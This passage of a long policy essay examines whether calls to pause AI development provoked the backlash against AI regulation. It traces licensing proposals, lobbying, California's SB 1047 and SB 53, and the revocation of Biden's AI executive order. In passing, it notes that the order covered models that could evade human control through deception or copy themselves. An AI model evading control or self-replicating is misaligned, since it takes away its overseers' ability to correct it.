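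Licensing threatened companies much more than a pause did, because senators from both parties were backing it. It was also easy to attack, since a startup might never get a license, and a company that releases its models for anyone to download might not be able to meet the conditions. Andreessen's argument that some supporters of AI regulation were "bootleggers" who stood to profit from it had fitted the pause letter badly, but it worked quite well against a licensing scheme proposed by the head of OpenAI.

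Safety researchers were also pushing for licenses. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to a group of contacts and claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. A Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, made the email public that October. It focused mainly on Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism and financed mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2022 the foundation had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government. More than a dozen fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, including one in Blumenthal's office who had come straight from OpenAI.

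Critics called this a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and licensing might protect both companies from competitors. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected licensing to entrench the existing monopolies and to distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other harms of current systems. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules for frontier models would put the extra costs on those rich companies and so help smaller ones. Horizon's director said the program did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it also said it valued ideological diversity.

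The arrangement was legal, and small by Washington standards. Fortune (2023) noted that a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries, and that the five biggest technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But unlike corporate lobbying, a foundation paying the staff of senators who were writing AI bills was unfamiliar. The story made it easier to dismiss warnings about extinction as the product of one donor's network.

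This was a backlash against AI safety advocates, but pause calls had little to do with it. Raji and several other critics wanted more AI regulation, though of a different kind. They objected to the money, to licensing and to what they saw as science fiction. Open Philanthropy had been building this network for years before the pause letter, starting with $55 million for a Georgetown University think tank that opened in 2019.

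### The campaign led by IBM and Meta

Meanwhile, companies that disliked licensing had organized. By spring 2024, Politico was describing a loosely coordinated campaign, led by IBM and Meta, to persuade lawmakers that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would let China take the lead from the United States. The campaign's allies included the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI startups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch.

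Most of them had reasons unrelated to the letter. Meta gives away its models for others to download and modify, which a licensing agency might have forbidden. Rules on large training runs would ration the chips that Nvidia sells. Koch had opposed government regulation of many industries for decades. IBM had been asking since January 2020 for what it called "precision regulation", meaning rules for risky uses of AI but not for the technology itself. An IBM executive repeated the request in May 2023, at the same Senate hearing where Altman asked for licenses.

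The campaign seems to have persuaded some members of Congress. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, said in January 2023, two months before the letter, that he was "freaked out" by AI, and then called for regulation. A year later he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and no longer thought that Congress had to crack down on the most advanced models. He told Politico that being scared of them was not enough to justify a law, and that he would need to know what harm the law was meant to stop. The other co-chair, the Republican Jay Obernolte, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He called licensing "the wrong path" and said that the dangers of AI did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world", and that his colleagues had become more realistic about the technology.

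Politico credited lobbyists with the change, while the lawmakers said they had learned more. Both could be true, since lobbyists did much of the teaching. Craig Albright, who lobbies for a software trade group, called educating lawmakers "the primary thing that we do" and said that in Congress he was "pushing on an open door". Most of the experts available to advise lawmakers worked for the industry, and universities struggled to keep up. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy*, a study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues based on interviews with policy experts, counts this sort of influence over what lawmakers discuss as a route to regulatory capture. Capture in this sense can mean having no rules at all, which is nearly the opposite of Andreessen's complaint.

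Lieu's answer shows a failure by the people who had sounded the alarm. They got his attention, but a year later he still could not say which harm a law should prevent. He had asked for evidence about advanced AI and was not satisfied with what he got. But nobody in this account claims that a demand for a pause had offended him or pushed him to the other side.

### The Senate roadmap and Cowen's verdict

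On 15 May 2024 four senators, led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI policy. They urged Congress to raise federal spending on AI research outside defense to at least $32 billion a year. They also asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before the release of a powerful model, but they did not take up the licensing plan. The other three senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, had each employed a Horizon fellow, though Young's worked on biosecurity. The roadmap was friendlier to the industry than one would expect if the philanthropists had taken over Washington.

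In a Bloomberg column, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the AI safety movement had "probably peaked in March 2023" with the pause letter, which he had opposed at the time and which "got nowhere". He thought that by the time he wrote, the government was keener to speed AI up than to slow it down, and the companies were racing each other again. He excerpted the column on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *The death of the AI safety movement*.

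Cowen attributed the change to competition among the companies and to lawmakers' fear of China, which he thought the early history of Covid had sharpened. He did not say that the letter backfired, though people sometimes treat his account as evidence that it did. His date for the movement's peak is also doubtful, because the extinction statement, Altman's request for licenses, the Blumenthal and Hawley plan and Biden's order all came after March 2023. The movement's influence in Washington was probably greatest that autumn, so if the letter did harm it, the harm took at least six months to show. The calls also continued, with a much larger petition against superintelligence in 2025. Cowen was more convincing about what came next. He thought the biggest remaining obstacles to AI development were the hundreds of bills in state legislatures, including one in California.

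### The China argument before and after the letter

The fear of China that Cowen described, and its use against regulation, are much older than the letter. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that he supported asking people's permission for sensitive uses of facial recognition, but warned that American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors unless they were free to innovate. In March 2021, two years before the letter asking for a six-month pause, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence reported that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The commission, which Congress had set up and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, recommended raising federal research spending to $32 billion a year. The senators took their figure in 2024 from that report.

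After the letter, people also began using the argument about China against a pause. Within about two weeks, Schmidt said he opposed a six-month pause because it would "simply benefit China". Others, including people very worried about AI, agreed, and by June Andreessen was calling a Chinese victory the greatest AI risk. The argument is strongest against a pause, because a country that stops while its rival continues loses ground.

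The campaign led by IBM and Meta then used the argument that slowing down would help China against safety rules that would not halt development. The argument is weaker there, because a three-week test causes far less delay than a halt to all large training runs, and it may prevent an accident that would set the industry back further. Meta's position was also weakened by its free models, which Chinese companies can download as easily as anyone else. Its defenders reply that if American companies stop giving models away, the world will build on Chinese ones. That is a reasonable point about who sets the standard, but it has little to do with whether a company should test a model before releasing it.

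Pause calls may have helped the lobbying against regulation by making the comparison with China a routine part of any discussion of AI rules. Someone who had heard a good argument against a pause might apply it to a licensing requirement without checking whether it still held. This would be a real drawback of the calls, though probably a modest one, since Zuckerberg had already used the China comparison against a privacy rule in 2018. The argument also spread to matters that no safety campaigner had raised. In November 2025 a new coalition of technology companies, energy companies and investors was citing the "AI race against China" as a reason to build data centers.

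In May 2025, two years after calling for licensing, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* contrasted OpenAI's use of two heavyweight outside lobbying firms that year with Altman's earlier arrival in Washington "supporting broad AI regulation, not trying to avoid it." He had criticized the pause letter even when he wanted regulation, so the letter is a poor explanation for his change of position. By 2025, OpenAI also faced strong competitors, and the new president had promised to get rid of Biden's rules.

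## The campaign against California's SB 1047

The California bill Tyler Cowen had in mind in May 2024 was SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced that February. It would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against disasters and let the state sue them if they were careless. It did not ask anyone to pause. But the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the extinction statement, sponsored the bill through its political arm, and the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, supported it. If opponents punish moderate proposals for other people's radical demands, the campaign against SB 1047 is a good place to look for it.

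### What the bill required

In California, a bill's sponsors are the organizations that propose it and campaign for it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis from April, lists two sponsors besides the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. One was Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigned on AI. The other, Economic Security California Action, worried that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power that smaller companies needed.

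The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million. President Biden's executive order used the same computing threshold, and committee staff thought the largest existing models had used about a tenth of that. The bill also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) if they used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and spent more than $10 million.

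Before training a model covered by SB 1047, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan, and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

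The shutdown requirement sounds the most like a pause, but a developer only needed to be able to shut its model down. The developer would specify in its own safety plan when it would do so.

The first version was a little closer to a pause, because it barred developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, but it would have stopped only that particular model. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers had to declare a model safe before training it, which they could not do without training it, so the bill "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether." The committee's staff answered that a developer who could not make the declaration could still train the model with safeguards in place.

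Wiener and the committees kept amending the bill anyway. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), to abolish the disputed declaration, make audits compulsory, and exempt copies of a model outside the developer's control from the shutdown rule. In August, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, Wiener removed the threat of perjury charges and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The next table also shows SB 53, the law California enacted a year after the veto.

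| | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047, final | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 calculations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million | Over 10^26 calculations, with most duties only for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Before training | No start if unreasonable risk remains | Safety plan and ability to shut down | No conditions |
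| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, but the developer must publish a report on the model |
| Outside audits | Optional | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of development cost, then 30 percent | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

### How the opposition grew

In April 2024 the Senate committee listed nine opponents, all trade associations, including groups representing advertisers and manufacturers. Venture capitalists joined the opposition after the Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said that founders and investors felt "blindsided" and urged listeners to call their representatives. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that Y Combinator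 collected signatures from more than 140 companies. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is" between investors and safety advocates.

The opposition reached Congress in August. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a letter that she rarely commented on state bills and had not expected this one to move quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She and seven other California Democrats in the House later asked Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Google, Meta and OpenAI also sent letters, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

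The campaign's timing fits the explanation that regulation provoked the backlash. When the campaign began, the pause letter was more than a year old, but a binding bill had recently passed one house of the legislature almost unanimously.

Some of the letters were less independent than they looked. The National Venture Capital Association's letter, NVCA (2024), and the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, from a group of organizations and individuals, share a sentence warning of "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation, harm California's economy" and weaken American leadership. Someone evidently circulated a draft, so counting letters would overstate how many people reached these objections independently. Martin Casado, another Andreessen Horowitz partner, later told Fortune that he had been "actually driving the conversation", which he thought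 a venture capitalist should not do.

### What the opponents objected to

The most common objections were about cost and legal liability. Casado called SB 1047 the worst of the hundreds of AI bills in the country because it held developers liable, a break with decades of software policy. In a 14-page letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that startups would need expensive lawyers, and that the perjury rule would frighten executives into listing every conceivable risk. Wiener had answered that careless developers could already be sued under ordinary negligence law. The firm replied that contracts often block such suits when the loss is purely financial. This is a reasonable point, but the bill was mostly about deaths and destruction.

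The firm was less convincing on whom the bill covered. It said startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was the amounts they had raised from investors, not the cost of training one model. It also said at least three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 calculations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning. Those models had used that much in their original training, where the threshold was 10^26. The firm was right that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost, and the final version of the bill added one of $10 million.

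The objection about open-source models was stronger. Companies such as Meta give models away by publishing the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Opponents said that no developer could build a "kill switch" into copies it had given away. As the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception*, Wiener had already explained that the bill did not require this, and later amendments made it clearer. But a developer would still have been responsible for many modified copies. The Assembly committee's staff noted that a model's behavior could begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, whereas GPT-4 had reportedly trained on 13 trillion. The original developer would have been responsible even after much more extensive fine-tuning, using up to nearly a third as much computing as the original training,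 and staff wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible."

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist famous for her work on image recognition, made a similar case in a Fortune column that August. She thought the bill would hurt universities and small developers who depend on open models, while doing nothing about bias or deepfakes. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup, World Labs, but academics without such ties also objected.

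Many opponents wanted Congress to act instead. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that conflicting state rules would fragment the market and that the federal government was already writing safety guidance. OpenAI also said frontier AI was a federal matter. This was consistent with Altman's 2023 request for federal licensing, but Congress had passed no such law since. Supporters of the bill asked whether OpenAI would back an identical federal law.

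Several of these documents mentioned China, usually as a supporting argument. Andreessen Horowitz warned that Chinese companies were catching up, and the Chamber's coalition warned that other countries might come to dominate AI. After lawmakers dropped the disputed declaration, the coalition no longer had a basis for its earlier claim that the bill would prevent training altogether. The remaining argument was about how much testing and paperwork would slow American developers.

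### Did anyone hold the pause against it?

Opponents could have used the public record to present SB 1047 as the first step towards a ban. Staff in both houses quoted the pause letter at length as a reason why the bill was needed, and put its demand for a six-month halt in bold type. The Future of Life Institute had asked the Senate committee to make the bill stricter.

Yet three of the main documents, the Chamber's August alert, Midha's interview and Newsom's veto message, mention neither the pause letter nor the sponsors. In its letter, Andreessen Horowitz first assures Wiener that it trusts his intentions, then lists seven main objections, none of them about the sponsors' beliefs.

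Instead, some opponents ridiculed the idea of catastrophe. Chamber of Progress, a trade group, wrote that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". Midha said that safety concerns were "largely science fiction" and that a model was very unlikely to become Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The House Democrats were more polite in their letter to the Assembly's speaker, which favored action on demonstrable harms such as scams over rules on "speculative misuse", according to the House Science Committee Democrats. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, came close to attacking the sponsors' motives when he blamed the bill on a few deluded think tanks that believed in existential risk.

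The sharpest personal accusation came in July 2024, when the website Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had co-founded a company that tested AI models and might profit from compulsory audits. Hendrycks gave up his stake. The critics were in effect calling him one of Andreessen's "bootleggers", people who stand to profit from regulation, and that accusation did not depend on anyone having called for a pause.

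People who already laughed at talk of extinction may have been quicker to distrust a bill from the Center for AI Safety. That would have hurt the bill, but the public warnings also helped it. When Chamber of Progress called the threats imaginary, the Senate staff replied by quoting the extinction statement, which Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed. The two committees also cited the Asilomar Principles, a 2017 set of guidelines that warn of catastrophic and existential risks from AI. The legislature had endorsed them in 2018, so its interest in the subject predated the calls for a pause by years.

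### Support, polls and votes

Anthropic declined to support the July version of the bill and asked for changes. After Wiener made many of them, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though he was not certain. Musk endorsed the bill a few days later and said the decision was tough. He was the best-known signer of the pause letter and owned an AI company that the bill might have covered. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill. So in this case prominent people who had signed alarming statements were also willing to campaign for modest rules.

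Most polls found support for the bill, but the groups behind them had taken sides. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, found that most Californians supported it. The Economic Security Project, which is linked to one of the bill's sponsors, paid for a national YouGov poll that found similar support. A poll commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce found more opposition than support, but the bill's supporters considered its question heavily slanted. Few voters had followed the details, so the wording of the questions probably had a large effect on the results.

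The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry. The campaign had increased the number of senators voting against the bill from one to nine, even though the bill had become milder. But it had not come close to defeating the bill in the legislature, and now needed the governor to veto it.

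### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main stated reason was that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

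The Chamber's coalition had used the first argument in April, when it said that equating size with risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow. But Newsom disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did not, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. Nothing in his veto message suggests that the bill's supporters had frightened or offended him.

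Newsom's veto message may leave out his real reasons. Less than two weeks earlier, he had told a technology conference that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on open-source developers. He also had to consider Pelosi, the technology industry, and the companies that pay a lot of tax in his state. Zvi, a blogger who supported the bill, complained that the bill mostly asked companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. A broader bill covering smaller models, which Newsom's stated objection seems to call for, would have angered the industry far more.

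### SB 53 a year later

Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on frontier AI, including Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended publishing safety information, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Wiener put much of this into SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

The new law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. It dropped SB 1047's shutdown capability, annual audits and ban on releasing dangerous models, but kept the threshold of 10^26 calculations. Since Newsom signed a law with the same threshold, it is hard to believe that the threshold was the decisive problem in 2024.

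Opposition to SB 53 was weaker. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but the Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups still opposed it, and OpenAI wanted companies that met federal or European standards to count as complying. The Senate's 37 to 0 vote is weak evidence of agreement, because it came before the July amendments that added most of the duties on developers (Bennett, 2025, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*). SB 1047 had also passed its first Senate vote easily.

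Developers had objected mostly to SB 1047's provisions on liability, audits and responsibility for modified copies. The simplest explanation for the weaker opposition to SB 53 is that it removed or reduced all of these. Big AI companies already published safety plans, so the new duties added little to their work.

Politics probably helped as well. By 2025 Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI, which gave Newsom, a Democrat, a reason to show that California would not back down. The expert group also let him say he had the evidence he had asked for. And after SB 1047, a law about publishing plans looked modest, which it might not have if Wiener had proposed it first.

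The bill's backers changed less. Wiener was still the author, and two of the three sponsors returned, including Encode, which had shortened its name. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor, and Li's involvement gave the new proposal a respected supporter from the other side. These changes may have reassured people. But Nathan Calvin, who had spoken for the Action Fund during the fight over SB 1047, was now working on SB 53 for Encode. OpenAI, which Musk was suing, subpoenaed Encode for its communications about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was involved with its critics, so even this dispute over the bill's backers was about a rival's money, not their views on a pause.

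## The revocation of Biden's executive order on AI

While California was arguing about SB 1047, Republicans were promising to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which used the same computing threshold. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to the White House. Marc Andreessen's account of why he endorsed Trump seems to link the revocation to alarm about AI. He says Biden's officials told his firm in May 2024 not to fund AI startups, because the government meant to control the technology through a few big companies. But Trump had promised to revoke the order about five months before that conversation.

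### What Biden ordered

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set out eight principles covering safety, innovation and competition, workers, equity and civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Most of its 110 pages directed federal agencies to study AI, write guidelines or use it more carefully.

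The order's main burden on AI companies was a reporting requirement. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. Companies had to tell the government about any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They had to describe their training plans, their protections against theft, and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of the largest computing clusters, which could perform 10^20 operations a second, had to report them too. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

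This duty gave the government information but no power to stop a training run or a release. It also applied to very few companies, since even the largest models of the time were probably below the threshold.

Parts of the order reflected the fears behind the pause letter and the extinction statement. Its definition of dangerous models included those that could evade human control through deception, and it required companies to report tests of whether a model could copy itself. The letter's backers did not get a pause, but the order's rule on computing clusters roughly met their request that governments track large pools of computing power. These provisions cannot simply be credited to the letter, because safety researchers at RAND and elsewhere were pressing officials for tighter oversight at the same time.

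Biden had other influences. His former deputy chief of staff said the president grew more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue machine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025). Companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI had already made public commitments welcoming outside oversight. The administration also avoided treating extinction as the main danger. Two days after the signing, Vice President Kamala Harris described to a London audience an elderly man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. "Is that not existential for him?" she asked, in remarks Fortune quoted the following July.

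### Trump's promise

Trump first promised to cancel the order at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023, about a month after Biden signed it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he claimed that the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had used AI to censor political speech. He said he would cancel the order on his first day in office and stop anyone from using AI to "censor the speech of American citizens".

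The order had little to do with censorship. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024) noted that the closest it came was a push for standards and watermarks for AI-generated content. Republicans were already angry that federal officials had discussed disinformation with social media companies, and Trump linked the AI order to that older dispute. He seems to have needed no prompting from the AI debate.

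The Republican Party put the promise in its platform in July 2024, calling the order "dangerous" and saying that it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The promise appears in a chapter on the economy, between others about cryptocurrency and space travel.

The party did not say which ideas it had in mind, but it most likely meant equity and civil rights. Biden's AI order had cited his 2023 order on racial equity under that principle, and Trump revoked both orders on the same day. Elon Musk and other Trump allies were also complaining about "woke AI", meaning chatbots with a liberal bias. If anyone's demands provoked this wording, it was probably those of researchers and officials worried about discrimination, not the pause campaigners'.

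Republican voters do not seem to have pushed the party to oppose the order. Ipsos found in autumn 2023 that over 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of its initiatives, such as standards and tests for AI safety. In a June 2024 poll that TIME reported, 75 percent of each party's voters preferred a careful approach to AI over racing to develop it first. The AI Policy Institute, which ran that poll, favors regulation, so the result deserves somewhat less weight. But on this evidence, the opposition came mostly from politicians, donors and trade groups. NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, complained that the order burdened small businesses and risked losing America's lead to China.

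In the same month, some of Trump's allies were drafting a replacement. The draft, described in The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024), would have started a series of large military AI projects and ordered an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". It would also have created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. Employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials, had worked on it. The institute said the draft was not its official position, and the campaign replied that only announcements from Trump or his team counted. Still, the people who wrote it evidently thought somebody should test advanced models, but objected to government officials doing so.

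### The two orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It was the 59th of 78 actions on the list, which also included orders on climate, immigration, Covid vaccination and racial equity. AI appears in the document only in the title of Biden's order.

Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend or undo whatever stood in the way of American "AI dominance". He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. One of the three advisers in charge was the investor David Sacks, the new special adviser for AI and crypto.

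Trump and his party gave these reasons along the way:

| Step | Reasons given |
|---|---|
| Iowa rally, December 2023 | The government uses AI to censor Americans |
| Republican platform, July 2024 | The order is dangerous, hinders innovation and imposes radical left-wing ideas; AI should rest on free speech and "human flourishing" |
| Order of 20 January 2025 | Biden's policies in general were unpopular, inflationary, illegal and radical, with particular complaints about diversity programs, open borders and climate rules; no reason specific to AI |
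| Order of 23 January 2025 | Existing policies hold back innovation; AI should be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas"; the United States should dominate AI for the sake of prosperity, competitiveness and national security |

None of them mentions extinction or a pause on AI development. Politicians often leave out their real reasons, so the pause calls may still have mattered. But Trump's speechwriters and lawyers could have attacked "doomers", as Andreessen had been doing since June 2023, and they did not.

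Trump came closest to complaining about a pause almost a year after the revocation. In a December 2025 order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". But Biden's order had not stopped AI development, since companies remained free to train any model they liked as long as they reported the largest ones.

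In private Trump may have taken the danger more seriously. According to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, one of Andreessen Horowitz's founders later recalled him saying that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because a world in which China won would be very bad. If the recollection is accurate, Trump had heard the warnings about AI and partly agreed with them, but fear of China mattered more to him. It is hard to see how a more tactful pause campaign would have changed that.

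Musk's role also fits poorly with the claim that calls for a pause provoked the revocation. He was the most famous signer of the 2023 pause letter, yet by the time of the revocation he was one of Trump's closest advisers, so signing had evidently not made him unwelcome. Fortune (2025) connected the wording of the January orders to his complaints about "woke AI". Some supporters of AI safety rules saw Musk as their best hope. In November 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation was collecting signatures to have him made Trump's special adviser on AI, partly because he had "consistently sounded the alarm about AI's potential risks" (The Washington Times (2024)).

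### The endorsement and the meetings in May

The strongest argument that alarm about AI led to the revocation is based on the actions of Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz. They endorsed Trump in a podcast in mid-July 2024, in which Horowitz read out the platform's promise to repeal Biden's order and said it "sounds like a good plan to me". They had also discussed AI policy with Trump over dinner. Andreessen had backed nearly every Democratic presidential candidate since Bill Clinton, according to The Free Press, but he went on to give at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

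The argument has three steps, each of which needs some evidence. Public alarm about AI, which the pause calls added to, led Biden's officials to seek tight control of the technology. Their plans drove the two investors to Trump. Trump then cancelled the order.

Andreessen provided the evidence for the middle step, but his emphasis changed over time. In July he gave three reasons for the endorsement, which Hetzner's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* summarized as taxes, AI and crypto. The tax was a Treasury proposal to take 25 percent a year of the rise in value of assets, even unsold ones, held by people worth more than $100 million. Andreessen thought it would force founders to sell off their companies bit by bit and would end venture capital. He called it "the final straw" and said it "tipped me hard on top of everything else". He also complained that Biden's financial regulators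 were trying to crush the crypto industry, in which his firm had invested heavily.

AI was therefore an important part of "everything else". Andreessen said the rules on very large computers would create a cartel, "an OPEC of AI", because only the biggest companies owned such machines. This misdescribes the order, which required owners to report large clusters but did not decide who could have one. He and Horowitz had also warned officials that regulating the technology itself, rather than particular uses of it, could end in a ban on some kinds of mathematics. By his account, an official replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, so that the research vanished, and could do the same for AI.

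After the election, the meetings with Biden's staff became Andreessen's main stated reason for endorsing Trump. On Joe Rogan's podcast he said that officials had told attendees not even to start AI startups, because two or three companies would run the field under government control. When Rogan asked what one does after a meeting like that, Andreessen replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quotes the exchange. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss much the same thing, and recalled officials saying "don't fund AI startups".

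Nobody else has publicly confirmed the account. TechCrunch (2024) noted that we don't know how others at the meetings remember them, and that the Biden administration's public measures were much milder than the plan Andreessen described. According to Techdirt, the founders later said they had met Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported approvingly that Sacks endorsed Andreessen's version in March 2026 and added that the officials responsible had since gone to work for Anthropic. The Trump administration was then quarrelling with Anthropic about limits on the government's use of its models, so Sacks had a reason to repeat the story.

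When Weiss asked Sam Altman about the supposed plan, Altman answered, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing". He said he had been in a room with the administration and other companies, and he doubted that Biden's people were competent enough to arrange such a thing (Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*). His denial is some evidence against the plan because OpenAI would surely have been one of the favored companies. But he was not describing the meetings that Andreessen attended, and the head of a favored company would hardly want to admit to a cartel.

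A misunderstanding seems at least as likely as a lie on either side. In the later account quoted by Techdirt, the founder complains that officials thought they knew that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". Many people in the industry made the same forecast about cost in 2024. An investor in startups might well hear it as a threat, particularly from someone who had just mentioned classifying physics. Biden's order is evidence against such a threat, since in it he told agencies to help small developers and to stop dominant firms from using their chips, cloud services and data against competitors.

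Even if Andreessen's account is entirely accurate, it cannot explain the revocation, because Trump promised to revoke the order in December 2023, five months before the meetings and seven before the endorsement. That month, Horowitz attacked the regulation of "math, FLOPs and R&D" (FLOPs are the arithmetic operations that Biden's threshold counted). He announced that the firm would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who would "kill America's advanced technological future". The firm had therefore decided to fight the order politically well before the White House could have told it not to fund startups. TechCrunch also noted that Andreessen had been warning against AI regulation since his June 2023 essay.

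The meetings may have decided which candidate the two men supported, and how generously. Their money and their dinner with Trump may also have kept him from dropping an old campaign promise, though the Republican platform committee had approved the passage about a week before the podcast. They and other investors probably had more influence on what replaced the order than on its revocation. Sacks, who hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his home, later helped run the review of everything agencies had done under the order.

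The first step, from public alarm to the officials' plans, is the weakest. Only the remark about classified physics resembles a pause, since the official was supposedly ready to end lines of research that were "leading in a bad direction". But the comparison Andreessen reports was with Cold War nuclear secrecy, and in these accounts he does not say that pause campaigners gave the official the idea. J.D. Vance, then a senator, came closer to making the connection. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, shortly before he became Trump's running mate, he worried that concern about AI was justifying "preemptive overregulation attempts" that would entrench the big technology companies. This is Andreessen's old argument about bootleggers, which is directed against rules and the companies that gain from them, not against a pause.

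### Thierer's rival explanation

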